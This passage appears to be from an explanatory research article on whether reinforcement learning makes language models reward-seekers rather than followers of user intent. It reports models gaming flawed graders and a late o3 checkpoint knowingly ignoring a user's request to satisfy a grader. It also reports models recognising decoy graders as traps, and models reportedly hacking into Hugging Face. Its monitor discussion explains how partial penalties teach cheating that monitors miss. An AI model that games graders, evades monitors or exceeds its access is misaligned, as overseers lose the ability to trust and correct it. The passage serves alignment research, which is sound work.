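The effect may not occur in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3 and didn't find it. Olmo 3 is an open model from Ai2 with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. Meinke, who worked on the o3 study, still thinks that models now become reward-seeking fairly consistently, and cites an incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Training had presumably never rewarded that action, so in Meinke's view it came from a more general pursuit of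 high scores.

None of these experiments directly tests the argument about variety. The o3 checkpoints differ in how much reinforcement learning they received, and the study doesn't compare runs with few and many environments. The results support the claim that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but the claim that varied tasks increase it more than repetitive ones still rests mostly on the toy model.

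### Which contexts could separate the two rules

A training context can favour the user's intent over reward-seeking only if the model is wrong about what the grader rewards. In the table, the user wants X.

| Context | The model expects a reward for | The grader rewards | Rule that gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate grader | X | X | Neither |
| Flawed grader, and the model notices the flaw | Y | Y | Reward-seeking |
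| Decoy grader | Y | X | Following the user |

A prompt from Højmark and colleagues shows what a decoy could look like. The user asks for an odd number, but data attached to the request indicate that the grader rewards even ones. A late o3 checkpoint knowingly ignored the user and gave an even number. Developers could train on many such prompts and reward the odd number.

However, the model may learn to recognize decoys. In some transcripts that Højmark and colleagues collected, models identified a stated grader preference as a trap, or chose the user's preference because they expected graders to reward that choice. A model that reasons this way gets full reward on decoy prompts while still seeking reward. Training has corrected its belief about the grader without changing its goal, and the two rules again fit all the data.

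Teaching the false belief through synthetic documents would make the decoy harder to spot. But once training begins to reward X, the model gets evidence that the documents were wrong. It can improve its score by giving up the belief, which may be easier than giving up the goal.

Repairing flawed graders is more straightforward, since it removes cases in the second row of the table. However, developers have to notice the flaws first, and penalizing cheating can create new flaws. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) explains that if a monitor catches only some of the cheating, penalties can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Keeping track of what the monitor can detect then gives a model an advantage.

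Their method, GRAFT, avoids the penalty. When a monitor detects cheating, the training update changes only a designated set of parameters, which the researchers remove after training. This also prevented some cheating that the monitor couldn't detect. So far they have tested it only on small models with simple monitors. Removing cheating also doesn't necessarily remove reward-seeking, since a reward-seeking model can refrain from cheating when it expects a grader to notice.

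Developers can also try to make following the user's intent more common before reinforcement learning begins, when a small lead may matter most. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, advises humility about how well anyone can currently predict the effects of interventions on a model's motivations. Developers can check whatever they try with the contrastive belief test, which fine-tunes copies of the model. They can then discard the copies without ever training the released model on the test.
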